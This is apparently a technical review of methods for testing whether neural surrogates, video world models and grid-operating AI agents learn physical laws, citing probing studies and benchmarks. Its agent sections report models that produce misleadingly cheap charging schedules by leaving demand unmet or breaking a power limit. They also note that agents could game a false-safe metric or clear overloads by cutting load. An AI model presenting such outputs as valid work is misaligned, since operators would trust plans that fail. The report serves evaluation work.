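Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, since every sun in their copy of the original dataset had the same mass. Fine-tuning on it weakened the model's record of speed and distance but left its record of mass intact. The narrow data may explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, which has only one sun. It explains the false laws in the table of formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned that version on about 9,000 systems with suns of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

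The findings conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.91 means the probe accounts for at most 83% of the variation in force, and Liu and colleagues found an R² of about 0.9 for their long-context model. Both results suggest a transformer with a long context represents the force approximately. An average error of 24.5% would be far too large for most control tasks.

The choice of method depends on how the model will be used. If a utility plans to run the model as delivered, it should test the frozen version. If it plans to fine-tune the model on its own logs, it should test again afterwards, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of logs could erase physics that the supplied model had learned.

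### A quantity that the model stores but does not use

Even a perfect result from a probe shows only that the information is present. Suppose a surrogate for the three-bus network receives the status of line 2–3 as an input and copies it into one of its internal values, but gives that value a weight of zero when it calculates the flows. A probe can read the status without error. When bus 1 sends 90 MW to bus 3, line 1–3 carries 60 MW with the network intact and 90 MW with line 2–3 out, but the surrogate predicts 60 MW in both cases.

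A tester can expose this by running the surrogate once with line 2–3 in service and once with it out, copying the status value from the second run into the first, and letting the first run finish. The prediction would rise from 60 to 90 MW if the model used the status, but it stays at 60 MW.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, apply this test to energy and other conserved quantities. A network usually spreads such a quantity over many internal values, so they first use a linear probe to find the combination that represents it. If *u* is that direction (with length 1), *h* the internal values for the case under test and *h*′ those for the other case, the donor, then the altered values are

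*h* + *u* × (*u*·*h*′ − *u*·*h*)

They repeat the swap for many pairs of cases and calculate the correlation between the change in the output and the difference in the conserved quantity. A correlation near 1 means the output follows the donor's value, and one near zero means the model does not use it. As controls, they swap along a random direction and along one fitted to shuffled data. The test is valid only if both controls give a correlation near zero.

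For a network trained to predict a pendulum's next state, the probe recovered energy with an R² of 1.00, but the swap gave a correlation of −0.01. Results were similar for kinetic energy in Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million weights trained by other researchers, with an R² of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.06. When Liao and Cao added an output that depends on energy, such as the pendulum's highest point, the correlation rose to 0.97. This is expected, since an output trained to predict the highest point has to respond to energy.

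The pendulum model doesn't use energy, but this isn't a fault either, because the pendulum's angle and speed already determine what happens next. An unused quantity is a warning sign only if the correct answer depends on it, as the flow on line 1–3 depends on the status of line 2–3.

The study's most useful result for testers comes from twelve models trained on a task that offered a shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, but under shifted conditions six models were right about 14% of the time and the other six were always right. For each model, Liao and Cao subtracted the swap correlation for its ordinary output from the correlation for an output that requires the quantity. They call the difference the deployment gap, though here a large positive gap is a good sign. The gap was about −0.13 for the models that failed and 0.66 for those that succeeded.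 Its correlation with accuracy across all twelve was 0.97, but this mostly reflects the separation between two distinct groups of models. The task was also artificial, so the result needs to be repeated on a real surrogate.

The swap test has two weaknesses that matter for power grids. A network may store several copies of a quantity, so replacing only one can miss that the network uses it. The test also gives misleading results for quantities that are a simple sum of the outputs, because changing the internal value then shifts the output through arithmetic alone. Power balance at a bus is such a sum if the surrogate's outputs are line flows. A tester is better off checking the balance directly and keeping the swap test for quantities such as line status.

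Probes can also miss errors in how a model predicts the next state from the current one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this on the pole-balancing task CartPole by adding noise to the predicted motion but not to the description of the current state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly as control got worse. The researchers instead propose having a world model predict its own internal values many steps ahead for a recorded series of actions, then comparing those predictions with the values the model calculates from what actually happened.

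By this measure, some successful controllers had hardly learned the dynamics. TD-MPC2, a controller that learns a world model, could solve CartPole and Pendulum, but its score on this measure was close to zero when it had to work from images. When the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the learned dynamics alone, performance dropped sharply. Good control, like accurate prediction, is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the physics.

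### Comparing the model with a known law

If engineers know the law, a tester can change the physical conditions in steps and compare the model's response with the one the law requires. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) applies this test to a transformer that converts recordings of a moving person into the signal a radar would receive. The law here is the Doppler formula, *f* = 2*v*/λ, where *f* is the frequency shift, *v* the speed toward or away from the radar and λ the wavelength. Neither *f* nor *v* appeared in the training data.

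The researchers multiplied the speed toward or away from the radar by a series of factors. According to the law, the frequency shift must change by the same factor each time. If *m* is the factor by which the model's output changes and *g* the factor that the law requires, the score is

1 − Σ(*m* − *g*)² / Σ(*g* − average *g*)²

The transformer scored 0.988 over the range of speeds that the radar can measure. Beyond that range it no longer followed the law closely, possibly because such speeds were also missing from the training data. Chen and colleagues also varied sideways motion, which under the law causes almost no frequency shift, and the model's output barely changed.

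A similar test works on a grid. Suppose line 1–3 has a limit of 100 MW and carries 80 MW, and the tester multiplies all generation and demand by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In the DC approximation, the flow must change by the same factors. A surrogate that gets the first three right but gives 1.2 instead of 1.5 scores 0.93, even though it misses an overload by predicting 96 MW when the line would carry 120 MW. The tester should report the error at each step as well as the score. To check for the forbidden effect, the tester can add 20 MW of generation and 20 MW of demand at bus 3, which should leave every line flow unchanged.

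This comparison needs only inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues also used the transformer's internal values and found that nine of its 18 components were enough to recover 91% of its score. Their study covers one simple law and one small model. They scaled the speed of the whole body at once, so the study doesn't show what the model does when only an arm moves faster.

A language model needs a different version of the test because it may simply remember the law. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes an invented world in which force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so objects stop the moment a push ends. The model must work out the rules from 12 observations of this world. The prompt never states the law, and it forbids words such as "mass" and "acceleration" so that the model cannot give a textbook answer.

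A tester could invent a grid in the same way, with power dividing between two routes in inverse proportion to the square of their reactance. If 150 MW were sent from bus 1 to bus 3, the direct line would carry 120 MW and the longer route 30 MW. A model that applied the real law from memory would answer 100 and 50 MW. A correct answer would show that the model can infer a law from evidence.

### Twenty-five regimes and eight kinds of dynamics

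Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, varied the conditions on a much larger scale. They tested five designs of physics foundation model, each in four versions, on eight kinds of simulated dynamics, including waves, fluid flow and chemical reactions. For each kind, they combined five time intervals between frames with five levels of complexity in the starting pattern. This gave 25 test regimes, only three of which were used in training. They also used three mixtures of training data and five ways of measuring error over time, for a total of 60,000 measurements.

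The table shows the error in new regimes as a multiple of the same model's error in the training regimes.

| What lay outside the training range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Complexity of the starting pattern | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Both | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Changing the time step between frames does not change the physics, but it increased the models' errors more than changing the starting pattern did. For waves, the error rose about ninefold when the frames were further apart than in training, and by a similar amount when they were closer together, even though closer frames should be easier to predict because less happens between them. The models had apparently learned a shortcut, how far a wave moves per frame, instead of how far it moves per second.

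Earlier training on other physics data did not reliably help. In 37.5% of the combinations of design and dynamics, a model with such training had a larger error than the same model without it. With such training, one design's error fell by 38% on one kind of dynamics and tripled on another. A quarter of the larger versions also did worse than the smallest. The error in the first predicted frame correlated strongly with the average error over ten frames (0.86) but not with how quickly the error grew (0.04), so a tester who needs long forecasts has to run them.

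Ratios like those in the table can make a more accurate model look worse. More complex training data slightly reduced the error at new time steps, from 0.436 to 0.424, but the ratio rose from 4.3 to 5.0 because the error in the training regimes fell proportionally more. An operator needs the error itself, preferably in megawatts or degrees.

Tests of this kind on power grids have given worse results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026) tested eight neural networks on a 14-bus grid with 50 layouts. They used an extremely lenient standard, counting a prediction as feasible in practice even if the typical mismatch at a bus was twice the typical load. When both the layout and the pattern of demand differed from the training data, the three networks that take the grid's graph as input produced no feasible predictions. Even when the training data included all the layouts, only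 8% to 19% of their predictions passed.

A developer may call a model "physics-informed", which usually means that training penalised violations of physical laws. This is not evidence that the model learned those laws. In *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025), errors were three to eleven times larger on unfamiliar grid structures, and a physics penalty made no statistically detectable difference. Sanghi and colleagues had more success with similar training, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

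### Choosing a test

The choice depends mostly on the tester's access to the model, but some of the work comes first and needs no access at all.

1. **Name the likely shortcut.** The tester writes down the law, then the simplest rule that would fit the training data equally well, and looks for inputs on which the two disagree. For the three-bus surrogate, one such input is 90 MW from bus 1 with line 2–3 out, where the law gives 90 MW on line 1–3 and the fixed ratio gives 60 MW. This step requires a description of the training data. A supplier who will not provide one leaves the tester guessing which conditions are new to the model.

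2. **With inputs and outputs only, test where the law and the shortcut disagree.** The tester varies one condition at a time, then several together, and includes changes that should have no effect. For a model that predicts the results of actions, held-out interventions belong here too. For a language model that answers only prompts, the tester adds problems with an invented law. A clear failure at this stage is enough to reject the model for those conditions, whatever its internal values contain.

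3. **With access to internal values, look into the conditions that nobody can reproduce.** Some faults are too dangerous to stage and too poorly understood to simulate. The tester can fit a linear probe for the quantity that would matter in such a fault, then swap its value between cases to see whether the output responds. If the probe finds nothing, the model may still store the quantity in a more complicated form. If the probe finds it but the swap has no effect, the tester should look for further inputs on which the answer depends on that quantity, and return to step 2 with them.

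4. **With permission to fine-tune, find out what adaptation does.** This step matters most if the operator intends to adapt the model. The tester runs the inductive bias probe with data that cover the full range of conditions, and gives the same data to an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network does equally well, the original training contributed nothing to the result. After the operator has adapted the model, the tester repeats step 2 on the final version, since that is the one that will advise the control room or send the commands.

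## Testing physical understanding in video models

Most of the models described so far predict physical quantities, so a tester can check their outputs with an equation. A video model predicts images, or its own numerical summary of them, which contain no voltage or force to check. Robots, vehicles and inspection systems rely on cameras, and developers are exploring video models as world models for planning. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* that physical errors in the predicted video may carry over into the plans. Suppose an inspection robot in a substation films a maintenance cart rolling behind a transformer. If the robot's model predicts images in which the cart never reappears, the robot may plan a path into the cart.

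Researchers mostly use two kinds of test. A violation-of-expectation test shows the model a physically possible event and an impossible one, and measures which it predicts worse. A continuation test gives the model the start of a filmed experiment and compares the video it generates with the rest of the footage.

### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists cannot ask infants what they expect, so they measure how long infants look at an event. In *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, an article for the Allen Institute for AI, Weihs and Kembhavi explain that infants look longer at impossible events, such as a toy car that seems to roll through a box. Their benchmark, InfLevel, applies the same method to AI models.

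For a model, "surprise" is just a name for prediction error. The model receives the first frames of a video and predicts what follows, and the error is the distance between the prediction and what the video shows. For a matched pair of videos, the score is

error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

A positive score counts as correct, so guessing gives 50%.

The best-known results come from V-JEPA, a Meta model. During training, it predicts an internal summary of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks without training it for the task. It chose correctly in 98% of video pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. On a private set of IntPhys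 videos, it did at least as well as people recruited online for every property tested.

The researchers also ran untrained networks as a control. On GRASP's videos about whether an object has support, these networks averaged 58%, so the videos contained some clues unrelated to learned physics. V-JEPA scored 98% on the same videos, but it did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions or solidity in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. A robot that handles objects needs to understand these properties. The results are also a best case, because the researchers used the number of past frames that worked best for each model on each property.

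*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using 1,416 game-engine videos with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The videos test whether models understand that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move continuously and cannot pass through one another.

Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way. The ball either rolls straight on, which is possible only without the brick, or suddenly changes direction, which is possible only with it. The ball's motion alone therefore does not show whether a version is possible.

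| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA's performance fell from nearly perfect to near chance when the scenes became more realistic. The Gemini score is outdated because Google has since released several newer generations of the model.

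Results from 2026 are a little higher. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal values of video models, and these scored about 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2, depending on the model and the property. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used image models trained only on still pictures. These models turn each frame into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so a video traces a path. The method flags the video whose path bends more sharply or advances less evenly. Individual image models scored 59% to 62% on IntPhys 2.

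*GEOPHYS* also reports 93.3% for a combination of four image models that follows whichever is most confident, but the single-model scores are a safer guide. If four models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them will be right in 97% of pairs. To reach 93.3%, the rule would have to pick a correct model almost every time there was one, and the individual scores are no evidence that the models' confidence is that reliable.

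Even a reliable 93% would not show that the method had learned physics, and its developers do not claim it has. A video played backwards traces the same path, so the method could not distinguish water pouring out of a pipe from water flowing back in. It might also rate an actual equipment failure as implausible, because failures are often abrupt.

### What the surprise score responds to

A model's error could be higher on impossible videos for reasons other than physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used simulated videos of a falling ball to separate physics from other causes. The ball fell toward either a solid platform or an opening, and it either stopped at that height or kept falling. The table compares V-JEPA 2's average errors within each scene.

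| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

The error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. The model would therefore have scored well on a physics test that used only the opening and failed one that used only the platform.

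The experiment also shows a problem with using surprise as an alarm. A benchmark can compare two matched videos, but a camera at a plant records only one version of events, so the operator has to choose an error threshold in advance and treat anything above it as suspicious. When the researchers set a threshold on separate scenes and applied it to new ones, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

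Surprise can also arise in the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the error there with the error over the whole predicted video. They used 150 pairs and a small V-JEPA model early in its training on recordings from cameras worn by young children. The two measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs. The whole-video score was right for 66 pairs, but for 19 of these the error at the violation gave the wrong result. Agreement rose to about 89% by the end of training, so the problem's size depends on the model. A tester can check for it by requesting the error map as well as the score.

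### Continuing a filmed experiment

Physics-IQ, the main continuation benchmark, uses real experiments instead of simulated ones. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck. They filmed each one twice with three cameras, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either up to the first three seconds or only the last frame of that segment, and generates the next five seconds. Most models also receive a description of the scene that does not reveal the outcome. Otherwise, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, a model may make an apple fall only because the prompt describes it falling.

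The score combines four comparisons with the real video: where movement occurs, where and when it occurs, how much occurs at each place, and how closely the pixels match. For location, the program marks every pixel where something moves in each video and calculates

area marked in both videos / area marked in either video

Two real takes of the same experiment never match perfectly, so the researchers defined a score of 100 as the level of agreement between two such takes. The best of the eight original models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. The benchmark has no human baseline.

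By June 2026, *GEOPHYS* had reached 64.5 with a generator called MAGI-1. MAGI-1 scored 50.0 by itself when given three seconds of video. The researchers then had it produce 16 continuations of each experiment and used their method to choose one. Always choosing the best of the 16 would have scored 72.9. The rise from 50.0 to 64.5 came from choosing among the same generator's outputs.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After correcting these problems and changing the scoring, they tested six newer models, which scored between 25 and 35. These scores do not contradict the 64.5, because the six models started from a single image, which cannot show how fast a ball is rolling. MAGI-1 also scored only 38.6 from a single image, even with the same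 selection method.

### Imitating the nearest training case

With real videos, it is hard to know whether a model was trained on something similar. Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024) by training video generators on simulated objects that moved and collided according to known physical laws. They therefore knew exactly which range of conditions the training data covered. The generators predicted motion accurately within that range, but outside it they imitated the nearest training cases instead of applying the laws.

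Suppose the training videos show balls moving at 1 to 4 metres per second, and a test video starts with one moving at 6. By the law of inertia, the ball will keep moving at 6 if there is no friction. A generator that copies the nearest training example will slow it to about 4, and the video will still look like an ordinary rolling ball.

Later work has found similar behaviour elsewhere, including in the orbit experiments and in the wave models that Chu and colleagues tested. Motamed and colleagues saw a visual example in Lumiere, a generator trained on real videos. Given a video of a red pool table, Lumiere immediately turned the table green, the usual colour.

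Motamed and colleagues read the Kang study more hopefully, as showing that video models can learn specific physical laws if the dataset is large enough. The two readings are compatible if "learn" means predicting accurately within the range of the data. The important cases for control are often outside that range. Operators try to prevent collisions, spills and falling loads, so their recordings will contain few of them.

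### Looking right and obeying the law

A video is realistic if it looks right to a viewer, and physically consistent if the quantities in it obey the relevant law. Motamed and colleagues measured both. To measure realism, they showed a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a real and a generated video and asked which was generated. OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic videos by this measure. Gemini identified them only 55.6% of the time, close to chance. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0, partly because it often cut to another camera angle, which the benchmark penalises. Realism and physics scores had no statistically detectable correlation across the eight models, although eight models are too few to rule one out.

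A video of a falling object can look realistic and still violate physics. An object dropped from rest falls a distance proportional to the square of the time, so after one, two, three and four equal intervals it has fallen 1, 4, 9 and 16 units. A generated ball might move smoothly, keep its shape and land at the right moment, but fall at constant speed, reaching 4, 8, 12 and 16 units instead.

Gao and colleagues measured such relationships in 40 tasks, including free fall, pendulums, reflections and melting ice. For each video, a language model first gives a score *C* from 0 to 100 for whether the objects persist and move without visible breaks. Other software then tracks the objects and gives a score *P* for how well they obey the law. If *C* is at least 80, the total is

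0.15 × *C* + 0.85 × *P*

The physics score, *P*, counts only if a video passes the visual check. All the free-fall videos from the eight generators passed, but their average total was only 26.6. At least 12 of those points came from the visual check, so the average physics score was at most about 17 out of 100. The measuring software probably did not cause the low scores, since it gave an average of 97.5 to animations that the researchers had made to obey physical laws.

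The best generator, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 across all tasks in October 2026. Scores varied widely between tasks, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Every generator scored above 93 when water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels. None earned any physics points when a floating block of ice with a stone inside had to melt. The water level should fall in this case, because the stone sinks and displaces less water than it did while floating.

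Human ratings are not a reliable substitute for measurement. When two people rated the physics of the same videos, they agreed on how to order a pair of videos only 57% of the time, counting ties. The software agreed with a human rater 52% of the time.

### Choosing a video model for control

A poor physics score is a good reason to reject a model for tasks that depend on the same physics. A good score shows that the model can predict some everyday events, but a controller also needs accurate timing. In tests by Rädsch and colleagues, the generator Grok Imagine Video scored 53 for where movement occurred but only 21 for where and when. A vehicle's model might correctly predict that a pedestrian will step out from behind a van, but half a second late. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would travel about 7 metres in that time, and the location score alone would not reflect the error.

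Most of these benchmarks test a model only on events it observes, but a controller needs to predict what its own actions will change. *Newton*, a benchmark for interactive world models, therefore tests whether a model follows actions as well as whether its physics is accurate. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that take actions as inputs, and all had larger errors when given the wrong action. That is encouraging, but changing an object's colour also increased the error, even though it had no effect on the simulated physics. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced one of the three models, had reported higher surprise when objects suddenly jumped to another place. A tester needs both the colour and the jump results to judge whether the model's surprise is specific to physics.

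A published score may also come from a different version of the model than the one on sale. Rädsch and colleagues ran OpenAI's Sora 2 on Physics-IQ in October 2025 and again in April 2026. With the same prompts and scoring, its score fell from 42.8 to 12.7. The earlier figure comes from a single run, but the later runs varied by only about one point. Rewriting the prompts then doubled the April score to 25.3. A buyer should therefore settle on the model version and prompts before testing, and test again if either changes.

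The most useful continuation test for a particular robot would use its own cameras and workspace. The tester could film each action at least twice from the same starting position, as Physics-IQ does, and give the model the opening frames and the command. The difference between the real takes shows how much variation no model could predict. Any further difference between the model's video and the real takes is the model's error. The tester can report this error in centimetres and seconds and compare it with the robot's safety margins.

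## Testing agents that operate simulated power grids

An agent decides which calculations to run, reads the results, and recommends or carries out actions, often over dozens of steps. Unlike a surrogate or a video model, which only makes predictions for someone else to use, an agent can choose the wrong action even if every calculation it runs is correct. Researchers therefore give agents a simulated grid, a set of tools and a task, and check the state of the grid afterwards. Some of these agents are language models that call engineering software, and others are controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

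### Checking the plan instead of the explanation

In December 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, published the results of a quiz that tested AI models on what grid engineers should know. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reported that GPT-5 got 63% of the hardest open-ended questions right, while four other models scored between 46% and 59%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer generations of models since, and EPRI now updates the quiz as new models appear. EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* describes a similar pattern, with the leading models doing well on standard questions and worse on expert ones, and web search helping only slightly.

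Besides quizzing a model on what it knows, an operator also needs to test whether its plans would work. Suppose an agent must supply 150 MW to bus 3 of the three-bus network as cheaply as possible, and the grid must survive the loss of any line. The agent proposes 90 MW from bus 1 and 60 MW from bus 2. This is the dispatch that failed the N-1 test earlier, because losing either line into bus 3 overloads the other by 50 MW. The agent correctly states that no line is loaded above 80% and that the two lines into bus 3 can together carry 200 MW. Its conclusion that one can take over if the other fails sounds reasonable but is wrong.

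A fixed answer key would have the opposite problem of rejecting valid plans. Dispatches of 60, 40 and 50 MW and of 100, 0 and 50 MW both survive any line outage, so a key that listed only one would reject the other. A second language model could grade the plans more flexibly, but *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) warns that such graders reward fluent explanations of unsound decisions. A program that recalculates the power flows accepts both valid dispatches and rejects unsound plans, however well they are explained.

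### Forty-one engineering tasks

Trashchenkov's benchmark applies this principle to 41 types of task, from short-circuit calculations to scheduling batteries and restoring supply after a fault. The agent receives a file of inputs and returns a file of numbers or decisions. A program then recalculates the relevant quantities and lists any violations; it does not use the agent's explanation. A solution that breaks a hard constraint scores 0, while a feasible one scores up to 1, depending on how close it comes to the best known solution.

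In June 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, found feasible solutions to 40 of the 41 public tasks and to all 41 new versions, which a generator produced from a secret random seed. The agent from the software company Cursor did equally well, and OpenCode, running a free DeepSeek model, solved 39 of the public tasks and 40 of the new versions. No agent did worse on the new versions, so there is no sign that memorised answers inflated the public scores. The tasks are too easy to rank the best agents, but they can still rule out weaker ones.

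The benchmark distinguished more clearly between cheaper models. The results depended heavily on the harness, the program that runs a model and gives it access to files and tools. The table gives the average scores of four models in two harnesses.

| Model | OpenCode | Aider |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.66 | 0.53 |

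Most of the lower scores in Aider, a code-editing tool, came from wrong answers rather than badly formatted ones. One agent reported a fault current a thousand times too small, and others planned to charge or discharge batteries beyond their limits. A utility should therefore test a model in the same harness the utility plans to use in practice.

The program that marks the answers can also be wrong. In one task, all three of the main agents located a fault in the same section of a network. Their answer matched the fault indicators and customers' complaints, but the program counted only a different section as correct. Trashchenkov traced this to an error in how the program modelled the indicators. The benchmark's reference solver used the same code, so it produced the same wrong answer. When every agent fails a task in the same way, Trashchenkov recommends checking the task first. The agents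 may still be at fault, as when all three failed a battery-scheduling task that turned out to be sound.

The networks have only a few buses, the marking programs use simplified formulas, and no task requires professional grid software. A perfect score therefore shows that an agent can use the methods on simplified problems, but not that it can apply them to a full-sized grid.

### Searching for the worst double outages

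In *PowerAgentBench-SS* ("SS" stands for steady state), Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to an engineer's daily work. A grid with 39 buses and 46 lines and transformers has 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous outages. The agent must find the 20 most severe pairs, but it may run an exact calculation for only 80. Severity is the sum of all overloads relative to the equipment's limits, plus a penalty if the outages split the grid. The marking program calculates all 1,035 cases.

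The agent can use two quick rankings to decide which pairs of lines to check. One ranks pairs by how heavily loaded the lines are before they fail, and the other by a rough estimate of the flows afterwards. Only an exact calculation can confirm a case, so the rankings don't count as evidence. The researchers ran four language models and several simple scripts on eight versions of the grid with different loads and generator outputs. The second column of the table shows how many of the 20 worst pairs each method reported and confirmed. The last column compares the worst case each method confirmed with the actual worst case.

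| Method | Worst 20 reported with evidence | Severity of worst case confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Script: ranking by line loading | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Script: mixture of rankings | 23% | 100% |
| Script: ranking by estimated flows | 8% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Script: random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 found about six of the 20 worst pairs on average, while the simplest useful script found ten. The model could have matched the script by calling the same ranking tool and checking the first 80 pairs. The share it found varied widely between versions of the grid, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The model may have followed the better ranking in half of the versions and the worse one in the rest, which would produce roughly this average and spread. This is only a guess, but a tester could check it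 in the logs, which record every command.

The logs also show two failures that have little to do with physics. Command-R confirmed 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report for only one of the eight versions, so most of its findings did not count. Mistral-Nemo stopped after an average of 28 out of 80 calculations. The measure in the last column of the table is too lenient to be useful by itself, because random choice reached 93%.

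### The false-safe rate

A missed outage matters more than an unnecessary warning, because the operator will not prepare for it. Mylonas and colleagues therefore define a false-safe rate:

dangerous cases that the agent did not both report and confirm / all dangerous cases

In the three-bus dispatch of 90, 60 and 0 MW, losing either line 1–3 or line 2–3 is dangerous. If an agent calculates and reports only the first outage, its false-safe rate is 50%. Mentioning the second without calculating its result leaves the rate at 50%. A second measure weights each missed case by its severity. If one outage causes an overload of 90 MW and another causes 10 MW, missing only the 90 MW overload gives 90% instead of 50%.

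The definition counts a dangerous case left out of the report as one the agent called safe, which is how an operator is likely to read the report. The false-safe rate therefore depends on how many cases the agent can report. In the 39-bus test, the most severe 5% of cases, or 52, count as dangerous, but the agent may report only 20. Even a perfect agent would leave out 32 of them and have a false-safe rate of 62%. A tester who wants a meaningful rate should let the agent report every dangerous case it confirms, and define "dangerous" by an actual limit. The tester should also report how many of the warnings were justified, since an agent can lower its false-safe rate by reporting everything it checks.

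Besides finding dangerous cases, the agents could use a tool that adjusts generator outputs in advance to make the outages less severe. One script used this tool and reduced the average severity of the 20 worst cases by 7.7%, but none of the language models tried it.

Because the test uses the DC approximation, an outage that causes a voltage collapse without an overload would count as harmless. The test covers only one grid, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 with newer models. The comparison with the script will remain useful after these scores are out of date, because it shows how much an agent adds to a method that costs almost nothing. A companion test, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), covers studies of how a grid behaves just after a disturbance.

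### Language models with and without a solver

Language models can also try to calculate the flows themselves. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, compared this with using a solver on four standard grids. In one version, the model received the grid data as text and had to write down every voltage and flow. In the other, it could call pandapower, an established program that solves the full AC equations. The researchers randomly changed the loads and generator settings 40 times for each grid, because the models had probably seen the original cases in training. The table shows the average errors for GPT-5.5.

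| Buses | Error in line flow, model alone (MW) | Balance residual, model alone (MW per bus) | Error in line flow, with solver (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 0.002 |
| 57 | 41 | 44 | 0.002 |
| 118 | 99 | 83 | 0.003 |

The unaccounted-for power was more than twice the average demand per bus on the standard 118-bus grid, which is about 36 MW. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also had residuals of 60 MW or more on this grid. The results would have looked much better if judged by voltage. GPT-5.5's average voltage error was only 0.7% of the nominal value, probably because voltages on a healthy grid stay close to nominal, so a guess near that value is usually almost right.

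With the solver, the balance residual was below a millionth of a megawatt. This figure comes from the solver's own solution, before the model passed it on, so it can't be used to detect copying errors. The line-flow errors are better evidence of those, and they are small enough to be rounding, so the models appear to have copied the results faithfully.

A second experiment shows how looking only at cost can mislead a tester. The task was to schedule electric vehicle charging at a site limited to 50 kW. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced schedules that cost an average of $63 a day, compared with $101 for the optimal schedule. They were cheaper because they left 265 kWh of the requested energy undelivered, compared with 28 kWh for the optimal schedule. GPT-4o's schedules also looked cheaper, but their peak averaged 77 kW, above the site's limit. When either model could call an optimisation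 program, it reproduced the optimal schedule on all 20 days.

Rojas and colleagues conclude that a system should report a number only if a trusted program produced it and it passed a separate check. This rule prevents invented numbers, but the model still has to choose the right action, which their third experiment shows can be hard. In that experiment, an agent based on GPT-4o received 39 faulty or stressed grid cases and tools to change generation, switch lines and cut demand. After each change, it could run the solver and try again.

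The agent with a solver removed every violation in 17 of the 39 cases: eight of 13 on the 14-bus grid, six on the 30-bus grid and three on the 57-bus grid. The model without a solver repaired three, but it had only one attempt at each case, so the difference partly reflects the number of attempts. The repair rate also doesn't measure how much demand the agent cut. An agent can remove an overload by disconnecting a town, so a tester should also ask for the amount of load lost.

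Other agents have had similar trouble. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) identified five agents built for grid work as of June 2026. All five could reportedly solve basic problems on small grids, but difficulties arose when they had to relieve an overload by switching lines. As they worked, they often kept information about the healthy parts of the grid and dropped information about the parts that needed attention. Few developers publish code that would let others check their results.

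### Restoring supply with poor information

The agents described so far had complete and correct data about the grid, but operators often work without it, especially after a fault. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested agents on feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to customers. When a feeder is damaged, protective equipment isolates the faulty section, and healthy sections beyond it lose power too. An operator can often restore them by closing a switch to a neighbouring feeder, but the extra load may exceed what that feeder can carry.

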